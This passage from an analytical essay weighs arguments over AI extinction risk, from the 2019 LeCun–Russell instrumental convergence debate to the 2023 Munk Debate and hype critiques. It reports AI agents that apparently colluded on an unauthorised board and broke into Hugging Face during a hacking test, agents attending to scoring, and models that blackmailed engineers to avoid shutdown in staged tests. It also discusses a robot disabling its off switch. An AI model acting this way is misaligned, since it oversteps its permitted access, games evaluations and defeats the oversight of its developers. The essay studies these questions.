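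2. Animals want to survive, and some want to dominate, because natural selection favoured ancestors who did.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they have no such wants unless someone builds them in.
4. A system without such wants will not try to take over.

Zador and LeCun pointed out that orangutans are among the most intelligent animals and live largely alone, and that female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. They thought dominance had more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. According to Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us*, LeCun later told the Financial Times that if the smartest people wanted to dominate, Einstein would have been rich and powerful.

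People who fear AI mostly accept the first premise. They call it the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system can be very intelligent and have almost any goal. It alarms them because it implies that a very intelligent machine won't necessarily be kind. Zador and LeCun found the same idea comforting because it leaves people free to choose the goal.

The third premise needs a qualification. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published in May, about a week before he signed the extinction statement, Bengio (2023) pointed out that companies and armies compete, thousands of engineers try small variations, and people copy whatever works best. He expected this to favour more autonomous systems. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think AI that can evolve might be dangerous "long before" it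 matches human intelligence. But selection by customers could just as well produce obedience, as thousands of years of breeding have in most dogs.

The fourth premise is the one that fails, and Stuart Russell had explained why within days of the article's appearance.

### The coffee-fetching robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that capable agents with very different goals will have the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. For example, someone who wants to get rich and someone who wants to cure malaria both need to stay alive and would both like more money, even if neither has an instinct for power.

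Russell's example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. He described it as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses among actions with known probabilities and rewards. The robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else, and a person nearby will switch it off on the way with probability *p*. If the robot ignores the person, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. Russell also gave the robot a button that switches off the person. If it presses the button first, its expected reward is 1. Pressing the button is therefore better however small *p* is, even if the robot has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

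Zador objected that real robots are not all-powerful and that people retaliate. If pressing the button has a probability *r* of ending the errand, the expected reward for pressing it is 1 − *r*, and the robot should press only when *r* is smaller than *p*. In a world with police, *r* would usually be larger, so Zador was right that attacking people is often a bad plan even for a machine that doesn't care about them. He added that a truly all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. People would have lost control of such a robot even if it killed no one.

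LeCun answered that the robot's interest in self-preservation ends once the coffee has arrived. He said that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and only someone incompetent would leave out a way to add more later. He also argued that any machine is physically vulnerable, and that a second machine designed only to neutralise the first would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

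The answer about safeguards works in the toy model. If the designers subtract a penalty *k* for harming a person, pressing the button is worth 1 − *k*, and the robot leaves the person alone whenever *k* exceeds *p*. But this penalty does not cover the force field, which harms nobody, so the designers have to think of that separately, and of each further case. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there were too many such caveats to write each one into an objective, and that people had strong incentives to sell the machine before they had finished.

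The coffee robot example refutes the claim that a takeover needs a drive to dominate, but it doesn't show how likely a takeover is. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that nobody in the thread had noticed they should have been arguing about probabilities: how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy for the kinds of objective a real system may have, or that a system learns to seek power in training.

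A draft philosophy paper, quoted in the comments on the June 2023 blog post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, suggests that instrumental convergence may be a weak effect. It considers a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires choosing among *N* options. The agent is "biased" towards an option if it picks that option with a probability above 1/*N*. If *N* is a billion, the agent can be biased towards an option and still be very unlikely to pick it. Similarly, someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. This is a good reason not to conclude that a machine will exterminate us just because power is useful. It is less reassuring about actual AI systems, because nobody gives them random desires. Companies train them to finish difficult tasks, most of which are easier with access,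 information and time.

### What the agents did in July 2026

LeCun had another defence in 2019 that was fair at the time. He told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said developers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their task without regard to any objective, so they could not depart from the task on their own. He knew of no good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for reaching an objective outside games and simulations.

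That description does not fit the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. An agent here is a running copy of a model that can use tools and take many steps by itself. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traced the attack to a swarm of the company's own agents. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

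Nolan reported in July that OpenAI's first explanation was that its models had wanted the answers to the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring worked. On either account, nobody had given them a goal involving Hugging Face. They went there because something in its systems looked useful for the test, as one would expect from Russell's argument. The agents also cooperated even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart, which is awkward for LeCun, who had traced the urge to dominate to social species.

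The incident is much weaker evidence for takeover than for instrumental behaviour. The agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what OpenAI had asked them to do, and a model that oversteps in such a test may still be harmless when asked to book a flight. About 500 of the 1,200 agents took no part in the attack. Trying to understand a scoring system also does not amount to trying to survive or hold power, and the attack did not test whether the agents would resist being shut down.

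Hinton believes that AI systems already resist shutdown. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of a public conversation, he said that AI systems had attempted to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down, and that they would naturally come to preserve themselves and seek power to achieve their goals. His personal estimate was a 20 percent chance of catastrophe within 20 years. The blackmail occurred in staged safety tests, in which researchers deliberately gave a model a motive and an opportunity. These tests show that current models can produce the behaviour Russell described without anyone programming it in, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

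### Clever enough to build it, foolish enough to misdirect it?

In the April broadcast, LeCun said it was very improbable that people would be smart enough to build super-intelligent systems but "not smart enough to design good objectives". This assumes that choosing good objectives is no harder than building the systems, and that anyone who can choose good objectives will do so.

LeCun had given Russell a counterexample to the first assumption. During the 2019 thread, he mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that the company had stopped because it had been pursuing the wrong objective, and wrote "QED". Some of the best engineers in the world had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people.

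LeCun thought the story unremarkable because, in his view, people take measures when bad effects emerge. He said that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so designers must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when something goes wrong. This position is better than the one he started from because it doesn't require anyone to get the objective right the first time. He also identified the disagreement well, as perhaps being about the risk of accidentally building a system that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and has bad objectives that can't be modified.

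The coffee robot has a reason to resist modification as well as shutdown, because if someone changes its objective to making tea, the coffee doesn't arrive. Facebook's ranking system couldn't stop engineers from editing it, so the company's success in correcting it is poor evidence about a system that could stop them. Bengio added in the thread that as agents grow more powerful, each mistake does more damage and leaves less time to react.

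Both sides used corporations as an analogy for AI. LeCun said that societies had for millennia used laws to set objectives for superhuman entities such as companies and governments, and that this would be easier with machines because engineers can alter them directly. He conceded that laws occasionally fail to do this, and called that failure a more immediate existential threat than AI. Russell said that fossil-fuel companies had foreseen global warming and outwitted the rest of humanity over it. Bengio's essay used the corporation as an example of an agent that obeys the letter of its instructions but not their spirit. Society wants useful goods and services, but it tells companies to maximise profit within the law, so they look for loopholes and lobby to change the law. The record of corporate law seems to fall between these views, since it has worked well enough that people still run the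 world, but often only after great harm.

LeCun also suggested letting AI do the supervising. If people can build systems clever enough to foil their attempts at setting objectives, he argued, they can build equally clever systems to set those objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces images, for example, and a second model, the discriminator, judges whether they look real. Bengio, whose group had invented the technique, objected that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stays fixed while the other model trains against it, he said, the other model settles on a single kind of output that the discriminator rates highly. He considered this a research problem rather than a reason for despair.

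Bengio summarized the quarrel by saying that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of solving the problem, while Russell would not, given what was at stake. Nobody in the thread had calculated a probability, but Bengio was probably right that the two sides disagreed about both how much risk there was and how much to accept.

The other assumption is that people who can choose good objectives will do so, but some people want to do harm. The fastest route to a rogue AI that Bengio describes is someone with the necessary skills building one to kill as many people as possible. An AI's lack of a drive to dominate would not stop that person, and neither would the skill of well-meaning engineers. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid harmful output, but users found ways around the training within months.

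### Safety before the machine exists

LeCun also argued that the discussion was premature, because nobody can design safety features for human-level AI without some blueprint of it, and no blueprint exists yet. He illustrated this with seat belts and cars in April and with turbojets in June. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, he said in Paris, because it had not been invented, yet turbojets later became extremely reliable. In 2019 he had compared the whole debate to arguing about the sex of angels. Later in 2023 he told the Financial Times that rules against existential risk made little sense while AI could not even rival a cat's ability to learn.

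LeCun's argument has some merit. He expected human-level AI to look quite different from ChatGPT, and if he is right, some of the safety work on today's chatbots will be useless. But the rest could still be informative, just as aircraft engineers learned a good deal from aircraft that crashed.

Russell replied in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that one can object to a general plan for building a future machine without knowing how the machine will work. Nearly all AI systems, he said, optimise a fixed objective that their designers specify. If designers keep to that plan and only make the systems better at reaching their objectives, a badly chosen objective does more damage, however the systems work internally. He concluded that designers should build machines that are uncertain about what people want and that avoid disturbing things whose value they don't know. Such a rule can be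 set before the design is known, just as people could have decided that a car needs some means of stopping before anyone had built one.

The comparison with cars and jets also depends on people being able to learn from accidents. When an early jetliner lost a wing, everyone on board died, but the manufacturer was still there to change the design. If claim 6 is true, an accident with AI might leave nobody to learn from it. The comparison only works if claim 6 is false, so it can't be a reason for rejecting claim 6.

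LeCun's arguments also conflict with each other. He wanted other people to wait for a blueprint of human-level AI before they worried, yet he was confident that future systems would have good objectives, submissive dispositions and working off switches. If it is too early to say anything useful about how human-level AI will behave, it is also too early to say that it will be easy to control.

### "I don't get it"

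Ng (2023) responded to the extinction statement in his newsletter the week after it appeared. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, he wrote that he respected Bengio and Hinton, who had signed the statement, but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He recognised other dangers, including bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power, but thought that benefits such as better healthcare and cheaper food outweighed them.

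The implied argument is that if AI could plausibly wipe people out, someone would have explained how, and nobody had. Ng mentioned only one route, an AI launching nuclear weapons by itself, and dismissed it because no nuclear power had publicly considered allowing that. He also liked Marc Andreessen's point that new technologies reliably set off moral panics. People once feared that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies. A history of false alarms is a reason to start out sceptical, but it doesn't show that any particular warning is false.

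Bengio, one of the signatories Ng named, had published an account in May of how AI could cause a catastrophe. He set it out as numbered hypotheses and claims, with objections and rebuttals. Bengio argued that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would soon outperform people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far more. In his view, engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so a superintelligent system could do catastrophic harm if it had goals of its own that did not strictly include human wellbeing. In one of his examples, people ask an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of the population, because its instructions were unclear about what counts as harm and people are the main obstacle.

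The extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May, does not explain how AI could cause extinction, but the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* presented Bengio's case for how it could on the same day. Late in June, after Ng's letter, the center posted *Catastrophic Risks from AI #5* (2023), part of a longer overview that covers competitive pressure, malicious use, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs.

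Ng and LeCun agreed with a good part of Bengio's argument, since both expected human-level AI eventually. They disagreed with its last steps, which are also the least supported. Bengio claimed only that a rogue AI could arise and could do catastrophic harm, and he wrote that current systems were not yet powerful enough. He did not explain in detail how the climate machine would get its virus made and released while people tried to stop it. He may not have needed to, since a club chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. But chess depends only on skill, whereas a takeover would also depend on armies, laboratories and electricity supplies, all of which people controlled in 2023.

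A better objection than Ng's is that by the time somebody builds a dangerous superintelligence, others will probably have systems nearly as good that they can use for defence. LeCun argued that a specialised machine would neutralise the rogue one, and compared it to a police force with jurisdiction only over AI systems. Bengio's essay doesn't adequately address this objection, because it mostly compares superintelligent AI with unaided people. But LeCun gave no evidence that the defender would always win, and whether it would probably depends on the kind of attack. A company can shut an intruder out of its computers within days, but vaccinating a population takes much longer.

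Ng wrote that he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, asked readers whom he should talk to, and promised to report back. Bengio, on the other side of the debate, wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (24 June 2023) that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". One of the people Ng spoke to was Hinton, in a recorded conversation. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, Hinton compared the danger to that of nuclear weapons, and both men wanted AI researchers to reach a consensus on the risks. The magazine also reported that Hinton favoured pausing work beyond GPT-4 and Ng opposed it, though Hinton had not signed the pause letter.

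Agreeing that experts should reach a consensus was a modest result, but most exchanges that summer produced less. It does not seem to have changed Ng's view much. By the end of October, SiliconANGLE (2023) was quoting him as saying that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate before an audience on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, spoke for the motion. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it.

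*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a blog post, reports that before the debate 67 percent of the audience supported the motion, 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end. A figure of 61 to 39 appeared briefly on the screen, and the organisers collected the votes by email instead. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a three-point swing to the opponents, which would make the final vote about 64 to 36. Global Nerdy, a technology blog, put the swing at four points.

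LeCun and Mitchell won because the side that gains votes wins a Munk Debate, but nearly two thirds of the audience still supported the motion. Munk Debates later advertised an article on the event by saying that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. That is a net figure, in which people who moved in opposite directions cancel out. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people answered the email, so a shift this small may mean nothing.

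The blogger, who supported Bengio and Tegmark and had expected them to win easily, thought Mitchell and LeCun had the weaker case but put it in more familiar terms. Mitchell called the fears ungrounded speculation and reminded the audience that people had always been afraid of new technology. LeCun argued, in the blogger's paraphrase, that "we will not be stupid enough to build dangerous AI" and that engineers could make a superintelligence benevolent by improving it step by step.

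### Would someone notice, and stop?

LeCun's fallback argument was that people would see the danger and act. He said in Paris that AI would still run "on a data center somewhere with an off switch", and that if it turned out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it". On Twitter that April, he had written that, at worst, nobody would find a way to make such systems safe and nobody would deploy them. This works only if developers notice the danger in time and are willing to stop, and if the switch works.

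The July 2026 breach gives mixed evidence on the first condition. Hugging Face, which had stopped the intrusion on its own, reported it to law enforcement, according to Nolan, and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. So the victim noticed the attack quickly, but the developer didn't. Someone who fears takeover can point out that the leading AI company lost track of hundreds of its agents for days. LeCun could fairly answer that a smaller company still stopped them.

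The breach also happened during a test. Testers have to run an AI system to find out what it can do, so testing a dangerous system is itself dangerous. LeCun's advice not to build an unsafe system is hard to follow when building it is how people find out whether it is safe. And if METR is right that the agents paid attention to the scoring, such systems may score well without having the qualities their examiners hoped to measure.

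OpenAI's actions partly supported LeCun on whether developers would be willing to stop. The company paused part of its training that summer. In its disclosure about the breach, which Nolan quoted, it said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market.

Ng's remaining argument, that AI could be switched off, relied on governments' power to make companies shut down their servers, a power they lack over pathogens. He was right about closed models, because an order to one company ends everyone's access to the model at once, as Anthropic's customers found out in 2026.

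An open-weight model has no such central point, and in this respect its weights are closer to Ng's pathogen than to his servers. If a government had ordered Meta to shut down LLaMA in April 2023, Meta could have deleted its own files, but the copy on Simon Willison's MacBook would have kept working. To shut the model down completely, the government would have had to find every copy in every country, including those on disconnected hard drives, and nobody had a list of the people who had downloaded the leaked files.

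The likeness is limited, because a file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it, and whoever runs it can also turn it off. Most owners would presumably shut down a downloaded model that started to misbehave, but some might not notice, might not believe the warning, or might want the harm. The largest models need data-centre machines, so a government could also order the firms that rent these out to stop hosting a given model. That would give authorities some of the control Ng had in mind, but only over models too big for private equipment, and one user had run even the largest LLaMA on a single data-centre chip. Bengio expected hardware to keep getting cheaper, and thought any hacker would then be able to add his own instructions, including "genocidal" ones, to an open model once such models were capable enough.

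LeCun's argument relied on an off switch, yet he was chief AI scientist at Meta, whose own model had just leaked beyond its control. He also wanted companies to release much more capable models on purpose. These views are consistent if he thought no model would ever be dangerous enough to need recalling, or that defenders with good models of their own would make recall unnecessary. But either belief would make the data centre and its off switch irrelevant to the argument. OpenAI could lock away its research prototype in July 2026 because it controlled the weights. If it had published them in June, anyone with enough hardware could have kept running the model.

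## Was the alarm hype that overstated AI and drew attention from present harms?

Ng and LeCun also called the alarm hype. So did AI ethics researchers, journalists and staff at Hugging Face, but they often meant different things by the word. Some meant that talk of doom exaggerated what AI could do. Others meant that it advertised the products it warned about, or that it distracted people from the harm AI was already doing through bias, exploited labour and misinformation. A critic can be right about one of these and wrong about the rest, because a warning may be true even if it helps to sell chatbots or crowds out other warnings.

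### Did the pause letter exaggerate what AI could do?

The week after the April broadcast, Ng (2023) wrote in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* that fear of speculative risks was "another form of hype about AI" and led people to overestimate it. Ng had overestimated AI himself, admitting in the broadcast that he had been too optimistic about self-driving cars. LeCun thought people were mistaking fluency for intelligence. He said that language models trained on about a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day, whereas a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He also said that such models "can't really plan" and could only reproduce plans they had stored.

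Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a more specific complaint in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, an article in AI Snake Oil, their newsletter debunking claims about AI. In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute had cited OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4 for the claim that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". OpenAI had publicised the model's results in exams for lawyers and doctors, but Kapoor and Narayanan replied that such exams reveal little about how useful a language model is in practice. They called the letter "criti-hype", meaning that the institute criticised the companies while repeating their inflated claims.

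The institute's use of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, by Bender, Gebru and two co-authors, was even harder to defend. It cited the paper for the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper," Gebru wrote, according to the Mail & Guardian. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Tegmark answered that a citation only means "we claim they're endorsing that sentence". But Gebru rejected that sentence, because she thought that crediting language models with human-competitive intelligence was itself one of the biggest harms the models caused.

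In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute stood by the phrase. Its better answer to readers who still thought AGI was hype was that AI systems were growing more powerful, nobody knew their upper limit, and people could already do harm with them. Its examples included a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a model for designing medicines to generate new biochemical weapons. This danger doesn't depend on human-level intelligence, so the argument holds even if claims about AGI are exaggerated. But the experiment is an example of misuse and provides little evidence about whether people could lose control of AI.

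### What AI models could do by 2026

LeCun's remark about planning was fairly accurate for GPT-4. METR rates models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes. That is a long way from competing with people at general tasks, so Kapoor and Narayanan were right to distrust the exam results.

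The same table lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, about 60 times as long. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A correction in March had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, which is small compared with the 60-fold increase. Most of these tasks involve software. A model that finishes a programming job of several hours has to divide the work into steps and change its approach when one fails, and it is hard to see how it could do that by reciting stored plans.

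A more direct test of LeCun's claim is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score at its release in March 2026 was about half a percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory of the task.

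AI improved nearly as fast at mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a collection of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5 percent of them in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent in September 2026, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch issued a corrected set between them after finding errors in 42 percent of all its FrontierMath problems. Still, the correction cannot explain most of such a large increase.

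Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about tests applies to these results too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. So a model can get much better at tasks without a similar gain in finished work that people want.

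LeCun has not changed his mind. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as saying that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He could point out that in 2023 he ruled out reaching it simply by scaling up models trained on text, and that companies have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning and surrounding software. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra show how much difference the surrounding software can make. But these systems are still built around language models, and they now plan well enough to do things that he had cited their failure to do as evidence of a missing ingredient. He may still be right about human-level intelligence, but his 2023 description of what language models can do is out of date.

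Ng's dates have held up better than one might expect from the benchmarks. His guess of 30 to 50 years put AGI between 2053 and 2073. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the expert panel's median date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The institute's definition is demanding, requiring the AI to beat a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site that uses a different definition, was October 2032 for the first general AI system.

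So Ng's view was close to that of experts in 2026, though in a separate report the Forecasting Research Institute thought recent benchmark results showed that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Nobody can yet say whether Ng or the Future of Life Institute was right about AGI. The Future of Life Institute's warning was closer to what happened on the narrower question of whether AI would soon become much more capable.

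### Why better models do not prove the danger

None of these measurements establishes claim 6. For AI to cause human extinction, a system must be capable of it, something must direct the system towards extinction or a goal that leads to it, and people must fail to stop it. METR's time horizons are mainly evidence about the first condition. A model that can work for 16 hours could use that time to break into a laboratory or to repair the laboratory's security, and we can't infer which it would do from the length of the task.

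Better models could reduce some of the risk because they are less likely to do damage by misinterpreting a request. But a more capable model with the wrong objective can do more harm and is harder to catch. Both effects are plausible, and benchmark scores don't show which is larger.

LeCun expected machines to surpass people within a few decades, but he also expected people to control them. Faster progress therefore counts against his timetable more than against his view that people would stay in control. It does weaken his advice to wait for a blueprint before working on safety, since there may be less time to wait than he thought.

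Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in 2025, when they proposed viewing AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), which hosted a notice of their argument, quoted them as saying that this was "not to understate its impact" but to stop treating AI like a separate species. Electricity changed almost everything people do, but it does not act on its own. If AI is like that, a perfect score in mathematics is no reason to fear extinction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are better evidence against the comparison than any benchmark, because nobody had told them to attack that organisation.

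### Did doom sell chatbots?

Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, made the fullest case that the alarm was advertising. In the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), published two days after the pause letter became widely known, he asked why Altman kept telling the public that he was "a little bit scared" of a product he was selling. Merchant argued that fear helped sales in two ways. People would try a chatbot out of curiosity if they heard that it might remake or destroy the world. And company managers, OpenAI's more valuable customers, would buy it for fear that competitors would adopt it first. He cited the historian David Noble, who had found the same fear behind much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s.

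Merchant also pointed to a real inconsistency when he wrote that OpenAI's leaders would not have put their technology into a search engine that billions of people could use if they believed it was so dangerous. Altman said early release let the company learn from mistakes while the stakes were low. He may be sincere, but this reasoning also serves OpenAI's commercial interests.

However, the argument fits the pause letter poorly, because OpenAI's leaders had not signed it and the institute was asking them to stop training their next model. It fits the extinction statement better, because Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it and it asked nothing of their companies. The Los Angeles Times report *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated Merchant's line about marketing, and Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning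 might be more of the same* raised the suspicion in its headline. Yet the signatories also included academics who were not selling chatbots, and Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely.

There is little evidence on whether the warnings increased sales. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the related claim that talk of extinction draws investment into AI. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the warnings were the cause. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had both attracted investors and caused the worry. That is probably right, although a smaller effect from the warnings would be hard to detect in such a boom.

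Critics were still calling the alarm hype in June 2026. The computer scientist Cal Newport coined the term "doom trolling" for the way AI companies publicise the dangers of their own technology. In *Dear AI Companies*, he compared a report Anthropic had just published about AI that improves itself to Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames. He called the practice hypocritical and thought it was damaging the mental health of tens of millions of people. Later that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their training and testing, which would be an expensive step to take only for publicity. But they did so after their safeguards had failed, so the pauses are weak evidence of why executives signed the 2023 statement, which cost them nothing. Even if the executives wanted publicity, the statement could still be true.

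### Bias, labour and misinformation

Two of the critics who said the alarm distracted people from present harms worked at Hugging Face. One was Margaret Mitchell, the company's chief ethical scientist and a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots". She told Reuters that the pause letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". (Melanie Mitchell, who spoke in the Munk Debate, is a different person.)

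Her colleague Luccioni, who had called the pause letter misdirection, made the same complaint in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*, this time about the extinction statement. She said the statement let companies like OpenAI divert public attention from questions about data consent, the legality of their systems and the false information those systems produce.

On 31 March the four "Stochastic Parrots" authors published a joint response through Gebru's research organisation, the DAIR Institute (2023). They wrote that the Future of Life Institute had ignored three existing harms: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, synthetic media were spreading oppression and damaging the information people rely on, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They also thought that phrases like "powerful digital minds" encouraged people to trust chatbots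 and to blame the machine for its builders' decisions. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for what their products generate.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell overstated how far the pause letter ignored present harms. In it, the Future of Life Institute had asked for liability for harm caused by AI and for ways to distinguish real from synthetic media, and the four critics endorsed the proposal on synthetic media. They were right that the letter offered nothing to the workers or artists. Their advice against describing AI as if it had a mind is sound for people using a chatbot, but the argument that humans could lose control of AI doesn't depend on the machine having a mind. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot takes over in order to deliver coffee, whether or not it feels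 anything.

Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the institute that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main areas of AI risk, but they thought it had picked an implausible version of the risk in each.

| Fear in the pause letter | Harm Kapoor and Narayanan considered real | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Machines flooding the public with propaganda | People relying on inaccurate output | CNET found errors in 41 of 77 articles drafted with an AI tool |
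| AI taking all the jobs | Companies gaining power over workers | People who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned under $2 an hour |
| Nonhuman minds replacing us | Security holes in existing products | Users had got almost every chatbot to leak confidential details |

They pointed out that the hard part of propaganda had always been getting it in front of readers, which a language model doesn't do. Open models that could write disinformation had existed for some time with no prominent case of anyone using them for it.

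Their distinction is less convincing for safety. They warned that hackers could make AI assistants shut down systems or spread worms across the internet, and that this required no leap in capability. They were right to worry about security, but the Hugging Face breach was both a security failure and a case of AI systems doing something their developer had not intended. Researchers who had studied either problem in 2023 would have had useful insights into the breach.

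### Who among these critics favoured open models?

Ng and LeCun were open-model advocates. Mitchell and Luccioni worked for a company that depends on people sharing models, but in these comments they argued for attention to present harms, and Luccioni also argued for transparency about training data. The "Stochastic Parrots" statement likewise asked companies to disclose data and designs, which they could do while keeping their weights secret.

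Kapoor and Narayanan objected that exaggerated fear gave companies an excuse to lock their models down, which made it harder for outside researchers to find security flaws. They also called containment a "non-starter" for small models, because a four-gigabyte version of LLaMA already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. They preferred product safety and consumer protection rules tailored to each use. On the day the extinction statement appeared, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) questioned the statement's priorities. Howard was an open-model advocate.

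Ng drew on the ethics researchers' arguments and thanked Bender and Narayanan at the end of his newsletter. But he also complained that the alarm might slow AI down, a concern Gebru was unlikely to share. An advocate who argued that the pause letter distracted from present harms, but also opposed rules to address those harms, could have been accused of inconsistency. Ng did suggest more transparency, auditing and public funding for research.

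### Can people worry about both?

The Future of Life Institute answered in its FAQ that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It said it had supported the EU AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave the same answer on Twitter when the extinction statement came out. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice was "yes/and" rather than "either/or". He added that ignoring present harms would be reckless, but that attending only to them would be equally reckless. The center's list of AI risks included personalised disinformation.

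These replies show that the organisers did not want to distract anyone, but people can do so without meaning to. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, explained how this might happen. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people take cues from one another about what matters, so calling something a global priority means asking for effort to be taken from elsewhere. The four, who included a vice president at Google, did not want research on extinction to stop. They disputed only claim 7, that the risk belonged beside pandemics and nuclear war. The editors of Nature wrote more bluntly that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

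In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this explanation. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would sound alike. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

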